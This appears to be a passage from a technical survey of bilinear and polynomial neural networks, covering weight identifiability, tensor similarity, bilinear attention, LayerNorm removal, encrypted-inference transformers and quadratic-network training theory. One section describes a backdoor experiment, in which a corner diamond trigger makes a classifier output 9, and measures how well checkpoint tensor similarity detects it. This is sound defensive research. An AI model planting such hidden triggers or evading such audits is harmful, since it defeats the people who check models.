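with at least two inputs and two hidden units. Squares satisfy this condition throughout a network whose layers never get wider, provided that it has at least two outputs. With one output, the last power must be at least three, which fits the example of aaᵀ + bbᵀ. Layers that widen are harder. With 128 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, the formula asks for a power of four. It is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one, so squares might still work at that size, but they cannot work with more than 8,256 hidden units, the number of distinct entries in a symmetric 128 × 128 matrix.

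#### What the theorem leaves open

The result does not carry over directly to bilinear layers in which W and V differ. We can rewrite each product as a difference of two squares, but doubling w and halving v changes the squares while leaving the product unchanged. For (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), this rescaling turns x₁² − x₂² into (1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)². Other scale factors give infinitely many more such pairs of squares.

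"Almost all weights" also excludes cases that training may make more likely. Usevich and colleagues prove that if a network has one more hidden unit than it needs, infinitely many weight settings compute the same function. Weight decay tends to produce low-rank layers, so trained networks may well have more units than they need.

Finite identifiability also allows two quite different networks to compute the same function. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two outputs, (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network computes x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² in its middle layer and squares them. Another computes x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂ in its middle layer, squares them, and subtracts the second square from the first to get its second output. The subtraction gives the right result because, as in the earlier two-layer example, the two outputs differ by (2x₁x₂)².

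Someone reading the middle layer would find a difference of squares in one network and a product in the other. Both readings are correct, and nothing about the function favors either one. A network is therefore not guaranteed to be unique even when, as here, each pair of successive matrices is unique on its own.

Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such cases are rare enough for global identifiability to hold under the conditions of their theorem. *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) proves global identifiability for a more constrained design, in which the same weights repeat across a group of symmetries. The proof covers every depth and every power from two upwards.

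*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies activations that are general polynomials instead of pure powers. It settles the shallow case for high degrees and ties the deep case to a conjecture in algebra. A proof for deep networks exists, but it requires a degree of at least 10d² − 9d + 4 at width d. At width 128 that is over 160,000, so the proof does not cover quadratic layers.

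#### Shortcut connections

Shortcut connections remove much of the freedom to change the weights without changing the function. In *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) studied networks without biases in which each layer computes x + (Wx)², squaring entry by entry. For almost all weights, the function determines every weight except for the sign of each row of W, at any depth. Unit k always adds its square to coordinate k, which fixes the order of the units, and no later matrix can undo a rescaling.

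A bilinear layer in a transformer does have such a matrix, P, so its hidden units can be reordered and rescaled even with a shortcut around the layer. Dahlgren and colleagues also describe exceptional weights that can change in more ways without changing the function. In one two-layer network, a weight α in the first layer and a weight β in the second affect the output only through α² + β². One can keep this sum fixed while gradually moving the computation from one layer to the other, so there is no fact about which layer performs it.

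### Tensor similarity

A network's function determines its symmetrised tensor, so one can compare networks through these tensors even when their weights are not identifiable. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as the cosine similarity of the two symmetrised tensors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. It lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

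A variant can be interpreted directly in terms of the networks' behaviour. It multiplies the two networks' outputs on each input and averages the products over independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. For polynomials, this average has an exact formula in the weights.

#### The quadratic case

For two symmetric interaction matrices A and B, the average is

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = Σᵢⱼₖₗ AᵢⱼBₖₗ E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ]

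For Gaussian inputs, E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] is the number of ways to split the four factors into two pairs with matching indices. Pairing i with j and k with l contributes tr(A)tr(B), where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The other two pairings each match an index of A with an index of B and contribute tr(AB). The result is

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2tr(AB) + tr(A)tr(B)

Let A have rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which gives x₁² − x₂², and let B have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which gives x₁². Then tr(AB) = 1 and tr(A) = 0, so the average of their product is 2. Calculating it directly also gives 2, because x₁⁴ averages 3 and x₁²x₂² averages 1. The same formula gives 4 for A with itself and 3 for B with itself, so the similarity is 2/√12, or about 0.58.

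| Functions | 2tr(AB) | tr(A)tr(B) | Gaussian similarity | Similarity without the traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² − x₂² and x₁² | 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| x₁² + x₂² and x₁² | 2 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| x₁² and x₂² | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The average output of xᵀAx is tr(A), so tr(A)tr(B) is the product of the two functions' averages. The other term, 2tr(AB), is the covariance of their outputs. In the last row, the functions have nothing in common except that both are positive on average, which gives them a Gaussian similarity of one third. Without the products of averages, the score is the correlation between the outputs.

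#### Deep networks

The full tensor of a deep network is too large to construct, but its tree structure makes the inner product affordable. Suppose the networks have layers with matrices P, W, V and P′, W′, V′. The calculation starts with G equal to the identity and, for each layer in turn, replaces G with

P[(WGW′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGV′ᵀ) + (WGV′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGW′ᵀ)]P′ᵀ

At each depth, G holds the inner products between the two networks' features. The sum inside the brackets accounts for swapping W and V. After the last layer, the trace of G is the inner product of the networks. The amount of computation grows linearly with depth, and the two networks can have different hidden widths.

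This shortcut has two limitations. First, the recursion never pairs two indices of the same network, so for a single layer it gives 2tr(AB) without the product of traces, and its score is not exactly the Gaussian one. Second, it symmetrises each layer separately to preserve the tree. A score of 1 still guarantees that the functions match up to a positive factor, but in deep networks a lower score no longer guarantees that they differ. For example, the recursion gives 0.41 for the two networks above that compute (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)², although their functions are identical.

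### Tracking changes during training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on checkpoints from four training runs. Three of the models have a single bilinear layer, for which symmetrising layer by layer loses nothing.

#### Forgetting a digit

One experiment trained a classifier on the SVHN house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit at a time. Training then continued on all ten digits as a control, next without the 9s, and finally with the 9s restored. Tensor similarity, computed between every pair of checkpoints, separated the stages that included 9s from those that did not. Similarity of the raw weights and a standard measure based on the outputs showed this separation much more weakly.

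The tensor has a separate slice for each output, so the networks can also be compared one digit at a time. After the 9s were removed from training, the slice for 9 resembled the one from before the network had seen any 9s, and was nearly perpendicular to the slices from the stages with 9s.

Another test used a second network with different random starting weights. The test took the second network's tensor after it had learned the digit 9, subtracted its tensor from before, and compared the first network with the difference. The similarity dropped when the first network forgot the 9s and recovered when the 9s returned. A change isolated in one network can therefore help to recognise the same change in another.

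#### A hidden trigger

In the backdoor experiment, 10% of the training images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and were labeled 9 regardless of the digit they showed. The network classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues measured how visible the change was by taking the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of it and subtracting the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

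| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond separate the checkpoints best, but that test requires knowing the trigger. The tensor separates them best among the methods that don't require the trigger, and an investigator can check all ten slices without knowing which digit the attacker chose.

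Using the score to audit a model would be harder. It compares checkpoints, so the investigator needs an earlier version that is free of the backdoor. Harmless changes to the training data also lower the similarity, as the forgetting experiment shows, so a drop is a reason to look more closely but not evidence of an attack. The score also does not reveal what the trigger looks like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to particular components.

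#### Modular addition and language

The third network learned addition modulo 113. Its checkpoints formed three groups, which correspond to the random start, the memorised training examples and the wave-based solution it ended with. The network kept changing long after its accuracy on new examples had reached 100%, and the frequencies it used settled only near the end of training.

The largest model was a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP layers and about 2.9 million parameters. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 checkpoints from its training on about 4 billion tokens. Existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several periods with sharp transitions between them. The model's performance on common word sequences also changed through most of training, which makes real transitions plausible, but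 the experiment does not establish what the model learned at each one. Of the four models, only this one is deep enough for layer-by-layer symmetrisation to matter, so some of the measured change could come from the model computing similar functions in different ways.

### Gaussian inputs and real data

One objection to tensor similarity is that real inputs are not Gaussian. A Gaussian "image" is random noise, and two classifiers could have very different outputs on noise while classifying every photograph the same way. Tensor similarity would then measure a difference that doesn't matter in practice.

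Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues examined this with small bilinear networks that had to find the second largest of four numbers. They trained the networks on nine input distributions, with five random starts each, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the outputs on the actual inputs. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight distributions. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, it was 0.61. Because the last number was never the answer there, many weights had no effect on the result but still counted in the tensor.

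The exception may be closer to practice than the other eight cases, because the MNIST classifiers trained without noise also had large weights on border pixels that are rarely lit. The test was also easy, with only four inputs. In six of the nine cases the networks got at most about half the answers right, because the inputs were symmetric around zero and the networks, which had no biases, could not distinguish x from −x.

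The method is also useful because it is sensitive to unusual inputs, since clean images gave almost no sign of the diamond. One could start the recursion from the covariance matrix of real data instead of the identity, which would weight each direction by how much the data vary along it. The score would then better reflect behaviour on real inputs, but it would depend on a dataset again, and a trigger in a direction along which the data hardly vary would be harder to detect.

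## Attention and normalisation in bilinear transformers

Replacing a transformer's MLP layers with bilinear ones turns only part of the model into a polynomial, because the attention and normalisation layers are unchanged. In the 2023 note, Sharkey worked out how much one can still learn from the weights of such a model when it has one attention layer and one bilinear layer.

### Paths through one layer

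An attention head adds a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions to the current position's vector. If e is the embedding of the current token, the vector that enters the MLP layer is

m = e + Σₕₛ aₕₛOₕeₛ

Here eₛ is the embedding of the token at position s, aₕₛ is the attention weight of head h on that position, and Oₕ is the matrix that turns the token's vector into the head's output. For an output direction with interaction matrix Q, the bilinear layer then gives

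mᵀQm = eᵀQe + 2 Σₕₛ aₕₛ(eᵀQOₕeₛ) + Σₕₛ Σₕ′ₛ′ aₕₛaₕ′ₛ′(Oₕeₛ)ᵀQ(Oₕ′eₛ′)

The first term depends only on the current token. The second pairs it with a token that some head attends to, such as "good" with an earlier "not", and the third pairs two attended tokens. For each kind of pair, the weights give a table with one entry for every two words in the vocabulary. A layer with 12 heads has 91 of these tables per output direction. Adding the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and the paths through the heads alone, completes the model. (Sharkey's printed formula omits the unembedding from the MLP terms.)

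The tables are exact, but the attention weights that multiply them cannot be computed from the parameters alone. A softmax exponentiates each position's score and divides by the sum over all positions, so the weight on one token depends on every other token in the text. Sharkey's expansion takes these weights as given. It also leaves out normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream before it enters each layer. Some models also normalise the queries and keys, so their attention scores are not bilinear either.

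A second layer complicates the analysis further, because its attention scores depend on the first layer's output, which already contains products of attention weights. Sharkey left models with two or more layers as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

*TensorLens* (2026) rewrites an entire ordinary transformer, including softmax and normalisation, as one tensor with four indices. The tensor depends on the input, so it must be recomputed for each text, much like the matrix that describes a ReLU layer for a given set of active neurons. Tarasov and colleagues contrast this with bilinear MLP layers, whose architecture guarantees a single tensor for all inputs.

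In a standard head without query-key normalisation, at least the scores have fixed tables. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) proves that for almost all query and key matrices, the symmetric part of a head's score matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and the rest are zero. A sum of products has the same pattern, as in the AND example. The antisymmetric part also affects the scores, unlike in a bilinear layer. O'Desky also summarises each trained matrix by a point in a three-dimensional simplex and finds that these points gather near those of rank-one matrices, but such a short summary cannot establish that the matrices themselves are nearly rank one.

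### Bilinear attention

Bilinear attention removes the softmax. Each head computes two sets of scores, with separate query and key matrices, and multiplies them entry by entry. If x is the vector at the current position and y the vector at an earlier one, the head's output is

Σ_y (xᵀW_QK y)(xᵀW′_QK y)Oy

Every term contains x twice and y three times, so the output is a polynomial of degree five, as *When Are Two Networks the Same?* notes. Two such layers in a row give a polynomial of degree 25. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, do not change the degree, because a rotation is a linear map.

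Because attention scores are not divided by a sum over positions, the weight on one token no longer depends on the scores of the others. In a first-layer head, an earlier token "A" therefore changes the score for "C" after the token "B" by a fixed amount for each distance between A and B. Elhage and colleagues tabulated similar effects for softmax models, but the strength of those effects varies with the rest of the text.

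Multiplying the two attention patterns acts like an AND. If one detects nouns and the other detects the previous position, their product is large only for a noun in the previous position. The resulting attention weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so a head can have no effect, whereas a softmax head always distributes a total weight of one.

#### Cost on long texts

Softmax attention compares every position with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. According to Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-Attention*, no exact algorithm can do substantially better under standard assumptions of complexity theory, and fast approximations require queries and keys with small entries. (Their own poly-attention puts a polynomial inside the exponential, so despite the name it is not a polynomial.)

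Bilinear attention can avoid the comparison. Let q and q′ be a position's two query vectors and k and k′ another position's two key vectors, each with d_h entries, where d_h is the head dimension. Multiplying out the product of their scores gives

(q·k)(q′·k′) = Σₐᵦ qₐkₐq′ᵦk′ᵦ = Σₐᵦ (qₐq′ᵦ)(kₐk′ᵦ)

The right-hand side is a single dot product between two longer vectors. One contains every product of an entry of q with an entry of q′, and the other does the same for k and k′. For example, if q = (1, 2), q′ = (3, 1), k = (2, 1) and k′ = (1, 1), then both scores are 4 and their product is 16. The longer vectors are (3, 1, 6, 2) and (2, 2, 1, 1), and their dot product is also 6 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 16.

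Now stack the longer query vectors for all n positions as the rows of a matrix Q̃, and the longer key vectors as the rows of K̃. Each of these matrices is a row-wise Khatri-Rao product and has d_h² columns. The whole attention pattern is Q̃K̃ᵀ, and if the rows of a matrix Y hold the value vectors, we can choose the order of multiplication:

(Q̃K̃ᵀ)Y = Q̃(K̃ᵀY)

The left-hand side builds an n × n pattern. The right-hand side first builds a d_h² × d_h matrix, whose size does not depend on the text's length, and takes about 2n·d_h³ multiplications in total. Softmax attention takes about 2n²·d_h, so the two counts are equal at n = d_h², which is 16,384 tokens for a common head dimension of 128. At a million tokens, bilinear attention computed this way needs about 61 times fewer multiplications than softmax attention, but at 1,000 tokens it needs about 16 times as many.

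#### The causal mask

A language model must predict each token from only the tokens before it, so a causal mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero. Softmax attention usually does this by setting the masked scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Bilinear attention multiplies the attention pattern by a fixed matrix of zeros and ones, which keeps the layer polynomial.

The mask interferes with the shortcut because K̃ᵀY sums over all positions, including later ones. A running sum avoids this by adding one position at a time and reading off each output before adding the next. Computation still grows linearly with length. But a softmax implementation can skip the masked half of its comparisons, so the length at which the shortcut starts to save computation rises to about 32,768 tokens.

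The running sum also changes how much memory a model needs to generate text. The sum has d_h³ entries per head, or about 2.1 million, however long the text is. A softmax head stores a key and a value for every earlier token, which takes less memory up to 8,192 tokens and more after that.

#### What the softmax could do

The shortcut works because the pattern Q̃K̃ᵀ has rank at most d_h², a limit that softmax patterns don't have. The limit only matters for texts longer than d_h² tokens, which is also where the shortcut starts to save computation. A causal mask can raise the rank (masking a pattern of all ones gives a triangular matrix of full rank), but the running sum must still hold everything the head uses from earlier tokens.

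Bilinear attention is also worse at singling out one token. Suppose a head should put half of its weight on one token out of 1,000. With a softmax, that token's score must exceed the others by about 6.9. If the head squares its scores instead, the token's score must be about 32 times as large as the others. Bilinear attention patterns therefore tend to be denser, with more tokens each contributing a little. This makes a head's output harder to explain, even though we know each contribution exactly.

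### Why normalisation is not polynomial

The common normalisation layers are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square r, the square root of the average of its squared entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. LayerNorm does the same, but subtracts the mean first and adds a bias at the end. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights.

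No polynomial can compute the division in normalisation, because the output always has the same length and a polynomial that stays bounded on all inputs must be constant. The division also means that any component that changes the length of the residual stream rescales the input to every later layer.

#### A ratio of polynomials

Some proponents of polynomial transformers nevertheless describe RMSNorm as a tensor network in disguise. For bilinear layers without biases, there is a sense in which this is right. Let B(x) be the layer's output for an input x with d entries, and ignore the learned multipliers, which fold into the weights. Dividing x by r divides the output by r², and r² is xᵀx/d, so the square root disappears:

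B(x/r) = d·B(x) / (xᵀx)

Both the numerator and the denominator are quadratic in x. Adding the shortcut connection gives

x + B(x/r) = [(xᵀx)x + d·B(x)] / (xᵀx)

which is again a ratio of polynomials, now with a numerator of degree three. The same step works for each further layer. The normalisation before the unembedding does bring in a square root, but it multiplies all logits by the same positive number, so it cannot change which token is most likely.

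This does not hold in a full transformer. If the layer has a bias, its output contains terms divided by r as well as by r², so it includes a square root again. In bilinear attention, each earlier vector enters three times, so its contribution is divided by the cube of its own root mean square. Each position then has a different square root, so no common factor can be taken out of the sum. Normalising queries and keys separately adds more square roots.

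Even where the ratio is exact, it is harder to interpret than a polynomial. The balance between x and B(x) in the shortcut formula depends on the length of x, so a table of interactions is no longer enough to work out a feature's effect without the rest of the input.

The simplest alternative is to divide by a number that does not depend on the current input. For example, the SVHN network of Dooms and colleagues divided by an average length, which they folded into the weights after training. The two-layer attention model in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* has no normalisation between layers. Before the unembedding, it divides the whole sequence by one number computed from the first token. The causal mask prevents this number from depending on later tokens.

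#### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

For larger models, researchers have trained with normalisation and removed it afterwards. Heimersheim did this with GPT-2 small by replacing each standard deviation with a fixed average. Replacing them all at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing them one at a time, with a little fine-tuning after each step, worked. The first token of a text and the end-of-text marker needed their own average at first, because their vectors are much longer than those of other tokens.

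The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. On web text, the best resulting model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that was fine-tuned the same way but kept its LayerNorm. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that keeps the standard deviation similar across positions. These are the losses on web text after equal fine-tuning:

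| Model | With LayerNorm | Without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

On The Pile, the largest model without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130 because of a very small number of sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out texts with tokens that never occur in the web text used for fine-tuning, the mean fell to 2.40. Like the stored constants in PolyNeXt, a fixed scale does not protect against unusual inputs.

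Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small made direct logit attribution exact. This common analysis estimates how much an attention head contributes to a token's logit by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding, with the normalisation scale held fixed. In the original model, the estimate's average error was about half the size of the true effect. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing an activation, did not become noticeably more accurate, so LayerNorm was apparently not its main source of error.

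GPT-2 still has softmax attention and an ordinary activation function, so these models are not polynomials. The method also may not work as well with bilinear layers, because their outputs grow with the square of the input and a fixed scale leaves more room for activations to grow.

### Polynomial transformers for encrypted computation

Cryptography researchers have had to remove the same obstacles for a different reason. Fully homomorphic encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so they need transformers that are polynomials throughout.

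Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) built the first polynomial transformer in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*. They replaced the softmax with a function applied to each attention score separately and scaled by the length of the text. Training was unstable when this function was a polynomial, whether a simple square or a high-degree approximation of ReLU. Their language models also did not converge with batch normalisation.

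They therefore trained with ReLU and LayerNorm and converted the model afterwards. A polynomial can approximate either function well only over a limited range, and the variances inside trained models ran from 1 to a billion. To narrow the ranges, they trained further with a penalty on large values, which in one model cut the largest variance from 3,300 to 300. They then replaced the remaining functions with polynomials.

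| Version of the model | Perplexity with 6 layers | Perplexity with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.98 | 16.89 |
| After changing attention | 19.07 | 16.98 |
| After narrowing ranges | 19.15 | 17.15 |
| Polynomial | 19.89 | 18.91 |

Giving up the softmax cost almost nothing. Most of the loss came from the final approximation, and it was larger in the deeper model.

#### Above a billion parameters

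Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2026), in *PowerSoftmax*, reached 1.4 billion parameters by staying closer to the softmax. Their attention raises each score to an even power p and divides by the sum:

xⱼᵖ / Σᵢ xᵢᵖ

With p = 2 and no division, this would be bilinear attention with two equal patterns. The GPT-style models used p = 4. Powers from 4 to 8 worked best in the tests, while p = 2 gave worse results and higher powers made training unstable. The patterns also became more local as p increased, which fits the argument that low powers spread attention widely. In the earlier example, with p = 4, one token would get half the weight if its score were only 5.6 times as large as the others.

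They started from a trained Pythia model, replaced its softmax, and fine-tuned it for about 17,000 steps to narrow the ranges. On eight benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt, the polynomial version averaged 52.9% and the original 53.9%. With five examples, the results were more mixed. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 56.8% to 48.7%. They ran full encrypted inference only on a 70-million-parameter model.

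The polynomials that replaced the division have a very high degree. Zimerman and colleagues used Goldschmidt's method, which rests on the identity

1/y = (1 + z)(1 + z²)(1 + z⁴)(1 + z⁸)…, where z = 1 − y

The product converges when y is between 0 and 2, and each factor doubles the degree. Their version uses 21 iterations and a chain of 22 successive multiplications, which allows a degree of up to 2²², or about 4 million, for one division. They used the same method for the inverse square root in LayerNorm, and approximated the MLP layers' activation function through a sigmoid.

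Such a polynomial only has to be accurate and fast enough for encryption, and it would be of little help to someone reading the weights. The repeated squaring is a stack of small products, so one could draw it as a tensor network, but each division would add about 20 layers to the tree. These models are good evidence that a polynomial can match an ordinary transformer at this scale. They are much weaker evidence that the low-degree polynomials from bilinear attention could do the same, especially since the one close relative of bilinear attention that both projects tried, squared scores, was among the less successful options.

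### Rules read from a toy language

So far, researchers have interpreted bilinear attention weights only in very small models. One demonstration used a two-layer model with no MLP layers, trained on an artificial language whose rules were known in advance. Some rules governed neighbouring words, so that "alice" was followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Others linked words up to eight positions apart, so that "big" was followed by "at" if "beach" had occurred earlier, and "old" was followed by "and" if "garden" had.

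The rules for neighbouring words were visible in the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, without running the model. The longer-range rules appeared in a table of attention weights between pairs of words. Two of the four rules stood out as positive entries, but the other two were negative, which at first sight suggests that the model suppresses the correct word.

The difference arises because the head's output matrix also contributes a negative sign for these two rules, and the two negatives multiply to a positive effect on the correct word. Softmax attention weights are never negative, so this cancellation cannot happen with a softmax. In bilinear attention, negating one of the two score matrices together with the output matrix leaves the head's function unchanged, so the sign of an attention weight has no meaning on its own. An analyst has to multiply the attention table by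 the head's effect on the output before interpreting either.

This test was easy because the rules were simple and the analyst knew where to look. Recovering all the computations of a bilinear transformer remains difficult even on toy tasks, and nobody has done it for a model the size of GPT-2 small.

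## How quadratic networks learn

The interaction matrices in the earlier sections come from networks that had finished training. Most theory about how training arrives at such matrices concerns a simpler network, with a single output and one hidden layer of m squared units:

f(x) = Σₖ (wₖ·x)² = xᵀQx, where Q = WᵀW

This is a bilinear layer in which V equals W and every output weight is 1. Q then has rank at most m and no negative eigenvalues. With enough units, some with an output weight of −1, Q can be any symmetric matrix.

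### Training as matrix recovery

The output is quadratic in the input x but linear in Q, because it is the sum of the terms Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. Each training example therefore gives one linear equation for the entries of Q. Reconstructing a low-rank matrix from linear equations is called matrix sensing. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) treats squared networks as the case of matrix sensing where the coefficients are the entries of xxᵀ.

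Suppose the labels come from (x₁ + 2x₂)², whose interaction matrix Q has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The input (1, 0) gives Q₁₁ = 1 and the input (0, 1) gives Q₂₂ = 4, but neither label depends on Q₁₂. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, Q₁₂ must lie between −2 and 2. If Q also has rank one, Q₁₂ must be −2 or 2. Restricting Q to rank one removes many more unknowns in high dimensions. With 784 inputs, it reduces them from 307,720 to 784.

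Learning a target with one squared unit, y = (w·x)², is the phase retrieval problem. It arises in imaging, where a detector records the intensity of a wave but not its phase. The data can determine w only up to its sign.

Results about matrix sensing do not automatically apply to quadratic networks. Many of them assume that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and *Greedy Pruning with Group Lasso Provably Generalizes for Matrix Sensing* (2023) notes that measurements of the form xxᵀ fail this condition even with unlimited Gaussian data. By the formula behind tensor similarity, if the learned matrix is off by Δ, the average squared error of the output is 2tr(Δ²) + tr(Δ)². The errors x₁² − x₂² and x₁² + x₂² have matrices of the same size, but their average squared errors are 4 and 8, because only the second matrix has a nonzero trace. Several of the papers below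 remove most of this effect by subtracting each unit's average output.

### Wide networks without bad local minima

The usual training losses are convex in Q, so a method that adjusted Q directly could not get stuck in a bad local minimum. But gradient descent adjusts W, and the loss is not convex in W. For example, W and −W give the same Q, but their midpoint gives Q = 0.

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) avoids the problem by adding one hidden unit at a time. The weights of each new unit are the leading eigenvector of a matrix that sums xxᵀ over the examples, weighted by how much a change in each prediction would affect the loss. The algorithm then refits the output weights. It provably comes close to the best small network, though it may need many more units. On a pedestrian-detection task, it trained a network of 40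 squared units faster than gradient descent did, with slightly lower error.

Later theorems cover gradient descent itself. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) proves that every local minimum is global for squared loss and any data. The proof requires at least 2d hidden units for d inputs, and fixed output weights with at least d positive and at least d negative. *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) proves the same for any smooth convex loss, with or without weight decay, when every output weight is 1 and there are at least d hidden units.

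The second theorem has a short proof. Let F(Q) be the training loss plus weight decay, which depends only on Q because the sum of the squared weights is the trace of WᵀW. Let G be the gradient of F with respect to Q. Gradient descent stops where WG = 0. Because F is convex, such a point is a global minimum if G also has no negative eigenvalues.

- If W has rank d, then WG = 0 forces G = 0, and the point is a global minimum.
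- If W has a lower rank, its rank is also below m, so some combination of the hidden units cancels out. In symbols, there is a vector c of length one with cᵀW = 0. Adding εcvᵀ to W, for any direction v, changes Q to Q + ε²vvᵀ and the loss by about ε²vᵀGv. At a local minimum this change cannot be negative for any v, so G has no negative eigenvalues and the minimum is again global.

In the second case, the network has enough spare capacity to add a squared unit in any direction. If no such unit would lower the loss, convexity implies that the network is at a global minimum. At any other stopping point, adding a unit in some direction v lowers the loss, so gradient descent with a random start can escape.

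Du and Lee also have a version for narrower networks. It requires m(m + 1)/2 to exceed the number of examples n, and adds a tiny random term to the loss. For 60,000 examples, 346 units are enough, even with 784 inputs.

These theorems concern the training loss, and a low training loss does not guarantee good predictions on new data. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues show that their networks can perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, when n lies between d and a constant times d².

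### How many examples a network needs

For Gaussian inputs, Du and Lee bound the gap between training and test loss by a constant times tr(Q)√(d/n). The bound does not contain the number of hidden units, so a wide network can generalise if weight decay keeps its weights small.

To find exact thresholds for recovery, researchers generate labels with a known squared network of r units and work out when a second network recovers it. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020) did this for phase retrieval with Gaussian inputs and at least d hidden units in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*. They proved that up to n = 2d, other solutions with zero training loss almost certainly exist in high dimensions. Above 2d, there is a positive probability that the target is the only solution. They also proved that idealised gradient descent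 always reaches a solution with zero training loss.

In simulations cited for comparison, gradient descent on a single unit needed about 7d examples, so the extra units make the same function easier to learn. A specialised message-passing algorithm needs only about 1.13d examples.

For targets with more units, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues counted equations to get a threshold of d(r + 1) − r(r + 1)/2, but did not prove it. At r = d this equals d(d + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in Q. The threshold stays at this value for wider targets, which Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik had studied in 2019.

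The counting formula fails in between. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) derived the exact threshold for centred squared units when r, m and d grow in proportion and n grows as d². For r = 0.2d, the counting formula gives 0.18d² examples, while the exact result is 0.34d². The figure of 0.18d² must be too low here, because such a network can fit up to 0.25d² examples even when their labels are random.

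Training can succeed long before the target is the only solution, because a small amount of weight decay selects the solution with the smallest trace. For noise-free targets with few units compared with d, Erba and colleagues obtained these test errors, where 1 is the error of a network that has learned nothing:

| Examples | Test error |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5rd | 1 |
| rd | 0.89 |
| 2rd | 0.31 |
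| 3rd or more | 0 |

With 784 inputs and ten target units, 3·r·d is 23,520 examples, or about 8% of the number of entries in Q. The result does not depend on the trained network's width m once m is at least d, provided the weight decay strength is adjusted to match.

In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) had already derived the lowest test error any method could achieve in this setting. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) later proved their prediction. In noise-free simulations, averaging networks from many random starts achieved this minimum error.

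Sample sizes of order d² matter because feature learning starts to improve performance at that scale. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023) found in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* that kernel methods are optimal when the sample size n grows only in proportion to d, but perform worse than neural networks once n is of order d².

### Why weight decay lowers the rank

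Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the loss. In the squared network this sum is tr(Q), the sum of Q's eigenvalues. If Q can also have negative eigenvalues, the corresponding quantity is the sum of the absolute values of all the eigenvalues, called the nuclear norm.

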